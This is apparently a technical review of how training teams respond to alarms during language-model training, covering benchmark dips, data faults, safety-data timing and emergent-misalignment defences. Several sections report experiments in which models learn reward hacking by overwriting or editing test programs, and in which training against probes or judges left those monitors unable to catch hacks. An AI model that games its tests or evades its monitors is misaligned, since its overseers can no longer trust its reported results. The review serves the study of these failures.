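Loss alarms can miss large temporary changes in what a model can do. The 3.7-billion-weight K2-Horizon model was 20,000 steps into the stage after pretraining when its scores fell by about 28 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and about 15 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The loss did not spike. At the next evaluated checkpoint, both scores were higher than before the fall. The largest K2-Horizon model had similar brief drops on two other benchmarks near the end of its training.

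An automatic alarm that rolled the run back after any fall of more than ten points would have discarded the training since the previous evaluation, just before the model reached new highs. If the dip was part of how the model learned, as in the Pythia models that Dahiya and Blondin studied, the replay would probably have produced it again. Requiring two low readings in a row would have prevented the rollback, but it would also have delayed the response to a real fall by one evaluation interval. Rerunning the test on the same checkpoint would take little compute and could rule out a faulty evaluation. *K2-Horizon* does not explain the falls, and without a twin run we can't tell whether a rollback would have led to a worse model or only wasted time.

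But a surprising score can come from a real fault. The Ling team found that abnormal results often appeared after the model had trained on a particular stretch of bad data, so it labels its test questions and training data by the same skills to trace such problems. Marin found a data fault in the final stage of its 32-billion-weight run (steps 160,000 to 192,000). The model scored about 22 points below the weakest comparable model on GSM8K because the training data included test questions in a different format, which made the standard format unfamiliar to the model.

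In the same stage, near step 190,000, the training loss shifted and did not return, while the validation loss stayed stable. The team concluded that its shuffling method had placed similar documents close together, so the data had changed and the model was fine. A monitor like K2-Horizon's could have classified an upward shift of this kind as a lasting failure. A rollback would then have replayed the same documents in the same order and set off the alarm again.

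Marin's team went back to step 160,000 and repeated the whole stage, about 1.07 trillion tokens of training, with a better shuffle and cleaner mathematics data. The average over 19 benchmarks rose from 63.0 to 65.2, and the GSM8K score rose from 54.7 to 69.1, although a few other scores fell slightly. The two versions are closely matched, since they shared a starting checkpoint, a length and a learning-rate schedule. However, the team changed the shuffle and the data together and later added Python code to the second version, so the gain can't be attributed to any one of these changes.

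## Experiments on alarms about reward hacking and shortcuts

The faults in these pretraining runs usually showed up in the loss or a benchmark score. Reward hacking may show up in neither, and the reward can keep rising while the model does less real work. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with a task in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model earns reward when a test program accepts its answer, but it can also edit the test program. The experimenters check the arithmetic separately, which gives a "true reward" that training never uses. When models learned to hack, the training reward rose while the true reward stalled or fell.

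The usual response to a behavioural alarm changes what earns reward, whereas a rollback or a lower learning rate doesn't change the objective. The model can therefore learn to avoid triggering the monitor instead of doing the task. If the alarm then stops, either the behaviour has stopped or the monitor no longer detects it.

### Penalising hacking in a coding task

Wong and colleagues tested such responses with ten random seeds per set-up. In their main experiment, they trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, on 992 programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. A program earned a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing the tests, but the model could also overwrite the tests. Without a monitor, all ten runs ended up hacking, meaning that hacked answers outnumbered correct ones.

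The study compared two monitors, both in place from the start of training. One was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The other was a judge, a larger language model that reads the answer. A flagged answer lost 3 points. The model still hacked in most runs, and the models trained with the probe solved slightly fewer problems after training than before.

A rough calculation suggests one reason. On a validation set, the judge caught 67% of hacks and wrongly flagged 3.5% of other answers, while the probe caught 51% and wrongly flagged 9.6%. At the start, the model solved about 20% of the training problems. If every program compiles and the monitors' error rates stay the same, the average rewards are:

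| Monitor and penalty | Hacked answer | Honest attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| Judge, 3 points | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Probe, 3 points | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Probe, 6 points | 0.4 | 0.5 |

With either 3-point penalty, hacking still earned more reward than honest work, so the penalty could fail even if the model learned nothing about the monitor. Doubling the probe's penalty makes hacking earn slightly less than honest work. This fits the experiments, in which heavier penalties and more sensitive thresholds suppressed more hacking.

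Easier problems also reduce hacking, because honest attempts earn more reward. When the model could solve about half the problems from the start, it hacked in six of ten untreated runs, compared with all ten on harder problems. Doubling the length of training on the easier problems barely changed the hacking rate, so they had not just postponed the hacking.

A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it worked as part of a response. Two judges scored about 85% on the validation set, but the model solved 19.4% of the test problems after training with the more capable judge and 12.7% after training with the other. Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors by flipping correct labels at random. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as real ones of equal or higher accuracy, probably because random errors have no pattern for the model to learn.

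A milder response is screening, which drops flagged answers from the update without penalising them. Even with perfect labels, the model hacked in four of ten screened runs, compared with all ten untreated runs. Screening clearly helped, as a split this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. It failed in four runs because the labels counted an answer as correct if it overwrote the tests but also solved the problem, so training could still reinforce the overwriting.

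### When the penalty did damage

Some monitored runs failed in a new way. Wong and colleagues call a run degenerate when its share of correct answers falls below half the original model's and the model is not hacking. The model may instead output a line of irrelevant code, blank space or garbled text. Twelve of their 670 runs were degenerate, all on the coding task. Two of these gave partial credit for passing some of the tests, and the other ten had a monitor.

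The riskiest set-up was a double-weight penalty that grew with the monitor's score, so nearly every answer lost points. The average penalty was close to the 3 points for a correct solution, and 40% of these runs degenerated. Training compares 16 answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score best. If the monitor penalises almost all of them, an answer that avoids the penalty by not attempting the problem can score higher than the others. In one run, nearly all the answers that the monitor flagged were false positives, and both the correct answers and the penalties disappeared around step 250.

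None of the untreated runs with the ordinary reward degenerated. If four of ten treated runs degenerated and none of ten untreated runs did, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in 23, so the penalty probably caused the degeneration. It is less clear whether the penalty left these runs worse off, because every untreated run on the same problems hacked. A model that outputs blank space is useless, but the team will notice its collapsed reward, whereas a hacking model appears to be succeeding. Showing clear harm would require degeneration in runs that wouldn't otherwise have hacked, such as some of those on the easier problems, but the study doesn't report results for this penalty on those problems.

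A second task, writing short biographies, provides better evidence of harm. The reward counted detail twice, so the model could score well by inventing facts. The table shows average scores on test prompts over ten seeds. The detail score reaches 1 at fifteen checkable facts, and accuracy is the share of the checkable facts that Wikipedia supports.

| Training | Detail | Accuracy | Writing quality |
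|---|---|---|---|
| Detail counted once | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Detail counted twice, no monitor | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| First judge penalty | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Improved judge penalty | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

The first judge penalty did not reduce the hacking, and the models ended up slightly worse on all three measures than with no monitor. Writing quality fell by 0.06, several times the standard error of the drop.

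The improved version used a more capable judge, a lower threshold for flagging and some easier subjects. It cut the hacking rate by 86 percentage points and nearly tripled accuracy. However, the untreated models still scored higher overall, at 1.46 to 1.25. The overall score adds the three measures together, with a small penalty for very simple prose. A team that judged the response by this score would have concluded that it did harm.

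In a third task, the model answered medical questions, and the hack was to agree with a patient's wrong suggestion. Improved monitors reduced the hacking rate by 22 to 23 points, and medical accuracy fell by at most 1.2 points. The intervention therefore worked on some tasks but not others, even with the same model and the same kinds of monitor.

### A quiet alarm after the response

In one coding run, the probe got worse at detecting hacks even though the model never hacked. Wong and colleagues had set the probe to be very sensitive, and at first it flagged about 60% of answers, all of them false positives. By step 400 it flagged almost none, so the run looked like a success. But the probe now caught only 48% of known hacks, down from 89% before the run. If the model had started hacking later, the team would have been more likely to miss it.

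A second monitor is only a partial safeguard. In three runs that used the judge as a penalty, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges not used in the training fell by 30% to 34%.

A monitor's effect also depends on how it is used in training. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) built a monitor on a 20-billion-parameter model before the model had learned to hack, then used it during RL. In one version, flagged passages earned less reward, and heavily flagged answers lost their reward for passing the tests. Hacking stayed low over 720 steps with all three seeds, and the models solved more held-out problems honestly than untreated models did. At the end, the monitor still detected nearly all of a set of known hacks. In another version, they trained the model directly to lower the monitor's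 score, and by step 720 the monitor no longer detected the same hacks.

In the successful version, the response clearly helped. A much simpler monitor worked about as well, but with a third monitor the reward collapsed, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu stopped the run early. As in the coding experiment, a plausible response occasionally ruined the training.

### The cost of acting on a false alarm

*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) also trained models on LeetCode problems, but tested each response to an alarm both with and without an available hack. The runs without a hack show how much a response hurts when there is no hacking to correct. The table gives results for Phi-4-mini, a model with about 4 billion weights. The last column shows how likely real hacking must be before the response raises the expected share of LeetCode problems solved.

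| Response | Hacking rate, hack available | Problems solved, hack available | Problems solved, no hack available | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 1.2% | 15.2% | – |
| Suppress a "shortcut" signal inside the model | 72.3% | 6.1% | 12.6% | 35% |
| Penalise answers that a judge flags | 31.6% | 8.1% | 15.0% | 3% |
| Subtract a penalty based on the signal | 64.8% | 4.2% | 12.7% | 45% |
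| Scale down the reward based on the signal | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.0% | 2% |

The break-even figures are rough. Wu and Tang attribute the differences in the no-hack runs to the small test set, so all four responses may do almost no harm after a false alarm. All four helped when the hack was real, and the best one also did almost no measured harm when there was no hack, much as normalising queries and keys did little damage in a healthy run.

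The table also supports repairing the environment. With no hack available, the untreated model solved 15.2% of the problems, more than with any response tried while the hack remained. Wu and Tang point out that restricting a model's access to its tests is generally simpler than intervening in its internal signals. A penalty is more useful when the team can't find or fix the flaw.

### What each remedy did to the true reward

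*Countdown-Code* measures true reward exactly, so it can show whether a remedy got the model solving problems properly again or only stopped the hacking. Khalifa and colleagues compared remedies on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Before RL, the model was trained on about 15,600 worked examples written by a stronger model, 1.2% of which happened to cheat. Without a remedy, the model cheated on 96% of problems in the final evaluation.

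Three of the four remedies were used during RL. One reduced the reward for a hacked answer from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. Another added a lenient or strict warning to the prompt. The third, inoculation prompting, openly asked the model to use the loophole during training and removed the request afterwards, so that the model would associate hacking with the request. The fourth removed the cheating examples before RL began.

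| Remedy | True reward during RL |
|---|---|
| Penalties | recovered and kept rising |
| Lenient warning | settled near 0.40 |
| Strict warning | fell to zero |
| Inoculation prompting | fell early, then partly recovered |
| Remove the cheating examples beforehand | rose to about 0.78 |

Every remedy brought hacking below 20%, so all of them would have counted as successes if hacking were the only measure. The strict warning suppressed hacking faster than the penalties did, but the model stopped solving problems. The warning therefore did not help the model do its task, though the result was not clearly worse than no response, since a model that cheats on 96% of problems can solve at most 4%.

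Even with the largest penalty, a hacked answer earned a reward of 0.25, while an honest failure earned nothing. The model still gained by cheating on problems it couldn't solve, which may be why some hacking remained. The penalties also reduced hacking on other programming benchmarks. On HumanEval, the hacking rate among answers that passed the visible tests fell from 38% to 15% as the penalty increased.

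The penalties relied on error-free detection, which few teams would have. Every hack in this task involves changing a file, so a simple check for file changes detects it. The coding penalties of Wong and colleagues relied on fallible monitors and did much worse. The comparison also covers only one model, and Khalifa and colleagues do not say how many runs each result is based on.

Removing the cheating examples gave the best result, but to do this after an alarm during RL, a team would have to go back to the earlier stage. Rolling back within RL would return to a model that had already learned from those examples.

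### One penalty at three different times

Most of these experiments applied their responses from the start. *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* (Xu, 2026) varied the timing. Xu trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer multiple-choice questions about videos, many of which depend on the order of events. To measure whether the model was using that order, Xu shuffled the frames and counted how often the answer stayed the same. A high score suggests a shortcut, such as guessing from the question's wording or a single frame.

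Without a penalty, the score stayed at 0.75 to 0.78 until about step 16, then rose to about 0.91 by about step 24. A second seed followed nearly the same path. Xu then resumed the run from checkpoints before, during and after the rise, and in each case applied a penalty for 50 steps to correct answers that survived the shuffling.

| Start of the penalty | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Before the shortcut formed | 0.60 by the end |
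| While it was forming | 0.74–0.78 |
| After it had formed | 0.78–0.88 |
| No penalty | about 0.91 |

This is direct evidence for acting early, because the three treated runs came from the same original run and had the same penalty for the same number of steps. All three scored better than the untreated run, but the earliest response helped most.

A delay helps here because the model is about to learn something the team doesn't want, whereas in the grokking experiment of Wang and colleagues, the team wanted the transition. The penalty also targeted one behaviour, while halving the learning rate slows everything the model is learning. The case for acting early therefore depends on knowing what is about to change, and the team could not tell this from the grokking alarm.

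The conclusion rests on one run for each starting time, and a longer run weakens it further. That run had the same penalty from the beginning, but the shortcut still formed, with its score peaking at 0.89 before falling to 0.67. So an early penalty does not reliably prevent the shortcut, and a late one might have worked better with more than 50 steps.

The penalty may also have damaged the model. In that longer run, accuracy on the normal videos was 61%, compared with 82% without a penalty. Xu argues that the shortcut had inflated the higher figure, which may be partly true. But under this penalty, a correct answer that stayed the same when the frames were shuffled earned 0, while a wrong answer in the right format earned 0.1. Some questions may have the same answer in any frame order, and the penalty would have discouraged correct answers to those. Xu doesn't report accuracy for the three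 timed runs, so those runs show that the model relied less on the shortcut, but not that it was better overall.

Acting before the shortcut forms would also be difficult in practice. The rise took about eight steps, so an alarm that waits for ten high readings in a row would go off only after the rise was over. Intervening that early would require a forecast, and *SimHack* (2026) tries to forecast reward hacking before a run begins.

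Early signs can also fade and return. In the first ten steps of Wu and Tang's experiments, both main models tried to rewrite the tests, mostly without success. Between steps 10 and 25, they went back to solving problems. After that, they found a rewrite that worked, and hacking took over. This happened with all five seeds for each model. A team that logged an alarm at step 5 and saw the attempts fade by step 15 might have dismissed it as a false alarm.

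The second rise came sooner when Wu and Tang limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update. A penalty that often falls on honest work might have a similar effect, though they did not test this.

### Fifteen steps' warning

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) argues from experience for acting on an alarm at once. Verma trained a model to answer questions by searching for documents and reading them. In a series of four failed runs, the model's behavior broke down first, with the number of search-and-read steps per question jumping about 15 training steps before the reward collapsed.

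Verma recommends treating a count above about 1.5 times its normal level as a warning, and responding by immediately saving a checkpoint, lowering the learning rate and limiting the updates that most reduce the variety of the model's choices. Waiting until the problem shows up in the reward would use up the lead time, and the newest checkpoints might already be damaged by then.

But Verma does not compare these responses with taking no action after the same warning. The observations support the warning sign, at least in this project, but do not show that acting on it would have saved any of the runs. The multiplier is a rule of thumb, and because the warning sign was drawn from failed runs, its false-positive rate is unknown. For example, a model that is learning to search more thoroughly might also take more steps. Verma's summary also lists one of the four failed runs as having run out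 of memory and another as having learned nothing, so the pattern may rest on fewer than four clear collapses.

Verma's explanation of the failures is another reason for doubt. These runs standardised each component of the reward, such as correctness and the cost of searching, separately before combining them. Because the components were correlated, their signals partly cancelled out. A lower learning rate would not fix that flaw, just as the tenfold cut did not fix the arithmetic fault in the QK-Guard study.

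Attempts to control the variety of the model's choices had mixed results in the same project. No setting of a uniform bonus for variety was stable. The more targeted method that Verma recommends kept variety at a healthy level in a later run, but it was part of that run's set-up, so the result does not show that the method can rescue a run that is already failing. Saving a checkpoint when the warning appears is easier to justify because it leaves the run unchanged.

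## Changing the data or adding safety training part-way through

If an alarm suggests that a model is picking up unwanted behaviour, a team can also change the training data, for example by adding examples of safe behaviour, removing harmful text or switching to a new mixture. In most experiments on such changes, researchers chose the timing in advance, and no alarm had gone off in the runs they changed. These experiments can show whether an early change works better than a late one, but not how often an alarm would prompt an unnecessary change or whether a run that is already going wrong responds like a healthy one.

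### Starting safety data early or late

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens, adding safety data from the beginning, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Each model trained only on safe text until the safety data was added. The safety data included harmful web text rewritten to explain the danger, and dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. In one version, they also scattered a special tag through harmful text so the model would learn to predict the tag in harmful contexts.

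They measured how often the models complied with harmful requests after pretraining, after instruction tuning (which teaches a model to follow requests), and after further training on school mathematics, because even harmless training can erode safe behaviour. They generated text both with ordinary decoding, which picks each token at random from the ten most likely, and with SafeBeam, which keeps ten candidate continuations and drops the half most likely to lead to the tag.

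| Test | Safest start |
|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding, after pretraining or instruction tuning | 20% or 60% |
| Ordinary decoding, after mathematics training | 20% |
| SafeBeam, at all three stages | 0% |
| SafeBeam, against attack text optimised for each model | 20% or 60% |

SafeBeam works only if the model predicts the tag reliably, and an early start gives it longer to learn which text the tag goes with. In support of this, a simple classifier could separate safe from harmful text more easily in the activations of models that started early. But the extra learning time doesn't explain why a later start was better against optimised attacks. For ordinary decoding, Sam and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that a model may need a general grasp of language before safety training can have more than a superficial effect.

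Models that started earlier also received more safety data. The model that started at 0% trained on the new mixture for 600 billion tokens, compared with 480 billion for a start at 20% and 240 billion for a start at 60%. Sam and colleagues argue that timing must matter too, because the models with the most safety data were not consistently the safest. That finding rules out the possibility that more safety data is always better. But the same pattern would appear if safety peaked at a moderate amount of safety data, regardless of when it was introduced. The results also appear to rest on one pretraining run for each start time.

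### Does late data work as well?

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Pretraining* that safety data can work even when added at the very end of pretraining. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens. Some of the models also trained on synthetic documents, such as news articles and stories, about an AI system acting well in a high-stakes situation. Each test question offered two actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown. Including the documents throughout pretraining cut misaligned choices from 45% to 9% before post-training (the later training that turns the model into an assistant). Adding them only near the end cut the rate even further. After post-training, the rate was 13.2% with the documents throughout and 15.2% with the documents only in an extra billion tokens at the end.

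The late runs resemble a response made part-way through, because they continued from checkpoints of the untreated model. On this measure, the late data clearly helped. Comparing the late runs with the early run is less fair, because the early run had about 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents and the late runs had 0.5 billion. The late data did far more per token, but it might not be better than the same amount spread over the whole run.

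The treated models also had lower average scores over seven capability benchmarks, with 45% for documents throughout training and 47% for late documents, compared with 49% for the untreated model. The drop with late documents was larger on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where the score fell from 53% to 47%. Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat the runs with other seeds, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

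Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (*Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, 2026) controlled the amount of data more carefully. They annotated about 10% of their pretraining documents with short first-person comments that apply a written set of values to the text. One model trained on these comments throughout pretraining and another only in the final stage, but both learned to predict exactly the same tokens. The match isn't perfect, because the late model also processed the annotated documents a second time as context.

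In the larger models, with 3 billion weights and 500 billion training tokens, starting early was better for values. On moral dilemmas unlike anything in the training data, the early model chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the late one, which did no better than a model without the comments. But the late model was at least as good at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). In models with 1.7 billion weights and 100 billion tokens, the gap on the dilemmas was only about 4 points, so a small trial could have missed most of the benefit of starting early.

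| Study | Amount of safety data | Early start better for | Late start as good or better for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam and colleagues | more with an early start | SafeBeam in most tests | ordinary decoding |
| Tice and colleagues | 11 times more with an early start | choices after post-training, slightly | choices before post-training |
| Minder and colleagues | same tokens to predict | values and unfamiliar dilemmas | resisting jailbreaks |

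The sharpest conflict is between Tice and colleagues, who found that late data worked almost as well as early data, and Minder and colleagues, who found that it made no difference on the dilemmas. One possible reason is that Tice and colleagues wrote thousands of documents about situations like those in each of their main test questions. Late data may be enough for situations it covers directly, but behaviour in unfamiliar ones may depend more on early training. This explanation is a guess, because the studies also used different models, data and post-training.

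Minder and colleagues also saw a small drop in capability in the larger models that were trained on the comments in the final stage. They could not tell whether the drop was random or whether learning the values had displaced other knowledge.

Late safety training does not have to lower benchmark scores. In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained finished base models on about 200 million tokens of safety and general reasoning examples. In the 8-billion-weight model, the success rate of harmful requests fell from 25.4% to 4.9%, and the average capability score rose from 70.3% to 77.1%. The training also taught these models to answer questions in a set format, which base models often do badly, so the safety examples may still have lowered capability despite the higher score. Zhao and colleagues ran this training at one fixed stage, so their main results don't measure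 the effect of timing.

### A temporary loss of old abilities

Changing the training data can temporarily make a model worse at things it already did well. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, named this the stability gap. They trained image classifiers on a series of tasks and kept mixing in stored examples from earlier ones. Accuracy on the earlier tasks still dropped sharply after each switch, then partly recovered. Infrequent testing can understate the drop. On one series of 20 tasks, the lowest accuracy on earlier tasks averaged 0.5% when they tested after every step, but 3.6% when they tested every 1,000 steps. The gap was larger when successive tasks were less alike.

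Their explanation divides the gradient into two parts:

g = αg_new + (1 − α)g_old

Here g_new improves the new task, g_old protects the old ones, and α sets the balance. At the switch, the model has already fitted the old tasks, so g_old is close to zero whatever the value of α, and the first updates improve almost only the new task. As the old abilities deteriorate, g_old grows and the updates begin to restore them. This would explain why performance drops severely even when a network trains on all the old data alongside the new, as *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) reports. Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026) found the same kind of drop and recovery in RL in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*.

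Language models can go through this dip even while their loss is falling. Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap*, continued training a 3-billion-parameter model on medical text. Its accuracy on medical questions fell during the first 5 billion tokens, then recovered and passed its starting level. Over the same period, it steadily improved at predicting medical text. The researchers think the model temporarily lost some of its ability to follow instructions, which it needs to answer the questions. A team that abandoned the new data at the low point would have missed the later gain.

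However, recovery is not guaranteed. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) trained Llama 2, a mostly English model with 7 billion weights, on Basque for 10,000 steps. They tested whether the model could still infer a simple pattern from examples, such as picking the largest number in a list. Perplexity, which is calculated from the loss, measures how badly the model predicts Basque text.

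| Training | Perplexity (lower is better) | Pattern test | Basque tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 44.7% | 27.4% |
| Basque only | 3.6 | 20.1% | 28.9% |
| Basque with 20% English throughout | 3.4 | 43.4% | 34.1% |
| Basque with English in the first 10% of steps | 3.1 | 42.9% | 35.1% |

When the model was trained on Basque alone, its pattern score fell almost to zero in the first few steps and never fully recovered. The abrupt switch harmed the model compared with the runs that included English, although the difference in perplexity was small. The gap on Basque tasks became clear only around step 3,000. A team that noticed it then and went back a thousand steps would have resumed from an already damaged model.

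The weights moved further in the first ten steps on Basque alone than in the entire run that included English. The learning rate was still warming up during those steps, so a gradual warm-up did not prevent the damage. The effect also depends on the model. Llama 3.1, which already predicted Basque well, scored 41.2% on the pattern test after training on Basque alone and 42.0% when the training included English.

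### Softening the switch

Replay, mixing some of the old data into the new, is the usual way to soften a switch. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey, finds that 5–15% replay consistently preserves general abilities, though the best share varies. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), one model trained for 65 billion tokens on a new mixture with 20% replay stayed within 1.2 points of its starting score on every group of benchmarks. Raising the share to 40% brought no clear benefit, and too high a learning rate damaged general abilities even with replay.

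A team can also phase in the new data. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a much smaller temporary drop in performance on an image task when the weight on the new examples rises gradually. *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes gradually changing a language model's data mixture during pretraining, and credits the gradual change with fewer loss spikes and less forgetting. Both methods suit planned changes better than urgent ones, because the old data keeps much of its influence for a while.

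A loss spike when the training data changes is not necessarily a reason to cut the learning rate. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) describes a large loss spike at the start of fine-tuning, which was worse at higher learning rates. The loss then fell below its starting level, and the higher rates still gave a lower final loss. The paper suggests that replaying pre-training data may help partly by reducing the spike, but leaves open whether the spike itself is harmful.

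### K2-Horizon's planned change

K2-Horizon's largest run shows how hard it can be to interpret the loss after a data change. At step 210,000 the team increased the share of web text and replaced some source code with worked reasoning about code. It kept the model's weights but discarded the optimiser state. Such a reset can disturb training, but the team also restarted the learning rate at a ten-thousandth of its peak and raised it over 1,000 steps. With β₂ at 0.95, the average of squared gradients would have been almost completely rebuilt after 100 steps, when the learning rate was still about a tenth of its peak.

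The loss jumped from 0.88 to 1.10 at the switch, then fell to 1.01 by step 50,000 of the new phase and to 0.98 by the end. It never returned to 0.88, but *K2-Horizon* points out that the two phases' losses are not directly comparable. Web text is usually harder to predict than source code, so the loss can be higher on the new mixture even if the model has not got worse.

The initial rise could therefore reflect harder data, a disturbance from the restart, or both. Measuring the loss of the last first-phase checkpoint on the new data, before any further training, would have separated the two causes. Tracking the loss on a fixed sample of the old data would have shown any forgetting. Benchmark scores can't replace these measurements, because the team did not run the second-phase benchmarks during the first phase.

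Rollbacks fell from 13.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 steps after the change. The new data, the new optimiser state or the later stage of training may have caused the drop. Without a run that continued on the old mixture, we cannot tell which from the log.

### Safety patches during harmful fine-tuning

A more targeted approach keeps the new data but limits what the model learns from it. Researchers have tested this against emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Safety data in pretraining may not prevent emergent misalignment, since Tice and colleagues report that theirs did not.

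Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared several defences. One is preventative steering, which uses a persona vector, a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to a trait. To find an "evil" vector e, they subtract the model's average activations under a helpful prompt from those under an evil prompt. During fine-tuning, they add the vector to the activations h at one layer:

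h′ = h + αe

Here α sets the vector's strength. Because the vector already supplies the trait, the weights need to change less during training to produce it. The vector is removed before the model is used.

Their other defences include a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions, inoculation prompting (here, instructing the model during training to be evil), and mixing in 5% of safe examples. The table shows misaligned answers to general questions, averaged over four harmful datasets, and accuracy on two harmless tasks. One of these tasks is arithmetic in which the symbols for operations such as addition have swapped meanings.

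| Defence | Misaligned answers | Altered arithmetic | Mathematics after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 34% | 90.7% |
| Drift penalty | 1.6% | 0.3% | 87.7% |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 35% | 38.3% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 36% | 91.0% |
| Safe examples | 1.0% | 36% | 91.3% |

The drift penalty stopped the model from learning the altered arithmetic. Preventative steering didn't stop that learning, but in RL it left the model far worse at mathematics than the 66.3% it scored before training. This is clear evidence of harm, because the figures average three seeds and include runs without the defence. At a fifth of the strength, steering only prevented improvement.

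Safe examples had the best overall results. For the first two columns, Kaczér and colleagues chose examples that were much harder for a misaligned model to predict than for an aligned one. Randomly chosen examples also reduced misalignment, but on one dataset they raised the share of incoherent answers from 19% to 26%. Most of the results outside RL come from single runs.

Preventative steering can also change a model's safety in ways that capability tests miss. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) used it while fine-tuning three models on data that encouraged either hallucination (making things up) or sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points as they increased the steering strength. But in a 7-billion-parameter model, steering against hallucination cut the success rate of harmful requests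 on one benchmark from 72.3% to 4.4%, even though the model still hallucinated heavily.

That side effect was welcome, but others were not. When Tang and colleagues steered a 14-billion-weight model against sycophancy, its compliance with unsafe prompts rose from 42% to 59% on one test, while another safety test showed a slight improvement. They ran each setting only once, so the smaller shifts may be noise. A team that checked only capability and the target trait would have missed all of these side effects.

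In these experiments the defences ran throughout fine-tuning. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), which tests preventative steering as a comparison method, also adds the steering vector at every training step and removes it at deployment. The results don't show whether the defences would work if they were started after an alarm. Preventative steering may be especially sensitive to delay, because it is meant to stop the model from learning a trait and may do less once the model has learned it.

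Switching a patch off early could also be risky. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues in which a little training without the drift penalty was enough for misalignment to spread again. For a short fine-tuning run, a team may do better to restart from the original model with safe examples mixed in. In the harmful fine-tuning tests, restarting would have meant repeating at most 5,400 training examples.

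## When to log, pause or act

A team that intervenes only after an alarm needs to know how often the alarm is right and what the team loses by acting on a false alarm.

### How often alarms are right

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, tested failure alarms on 300 real training runs with public logs. They matched each of 100 failed runs with two healthy runs from the same source. A run counted as failed if its reward collapsed, its loss jumped and did not recover, a value was no longer finite, or its KL divergence blew up. In RL, KL divergence measures how far the model has moved from its starting behaviour. The monitors ranged from simple threshold rules to large language models that read the log and the run's settings.

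In one test, each monitor received a stretch of the log that ended shortly before the failure. When the log stopped 2% of the planned training before the failure, the best language models ranked a failing run above a healthy one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When it stopped 10% before, the rate fell to between 61% and 67%.

The other test was closer to real use. The monitors checked each run at up to four points and could raise one alarm per run, with thresholds meant to allow one false alarm per five healthy runs. The table gives the results as shares of a run's planned training budget. The last column, calculated from the two before it, shows how common failure must be for stopping at every alarm to be worthwhile, if a team values compute saved on a failing run as highly as training forgone on a healthy one.

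| Monitor | Failures caught | Saved per failing run | Forgone per healthy run | Break-even failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-spike rule | 17% | 4% | 12% | 75% |
| Gradient-norm rule | 30% | 11% | 16% | 59% |
| Best language model | 36% | 7% | 15% | 68% |
| Boosted trees | 41% | 20% | 17% | 46% |

Boosted trees, a standard method that combines many small decision rules, did best, catching 32% to 51% of failures (95% interval). A threshold on KL divergence caught 51%, but that figure is inflated because Zhao and colleagues had used the same quantity to label 38 of the 100 failures. Even with boosted trees, stopping at every alarm would lose more than it saved unless nearly half of all runs were going to fail.

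When the trees caught a failure, the median alarm came 60% of the budget ahead of it. That is so early that the trees were probably recognising a failure-prone kind of run, not a failure in progress. Such an alarm is a reason to review the run's settings rather than roll back, because a rollback would only restore the same settings. The language models cited the run's configuration in 77% of their false alarms and 50% of their correct early alarms. In the correct early alarms, they tended to cite the shape of the curve and the gradient norm.

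A company with denser logs and more frequent checks could do better than this. The test also counted only warnings that came before a failure. But a monitor like K2-Horizon's, which relaunches the run after a lasting spike, mostly detects damage that has already begun.

### Monitors aimed at a known fault

A monitor can give earlier warning if its designers know what to look for. In *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion weights and deliberately reduced the precision of one part of the attention calculation. This produces biased rounding errors like those that Qiu and Yao traced. Because these errors point in a consistent direction, 10,000 of them add up to 10,000 times a typical error, compared with only about 100 times if they were random. Recent changes to the weights therefore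 become concentrated in a few directions.

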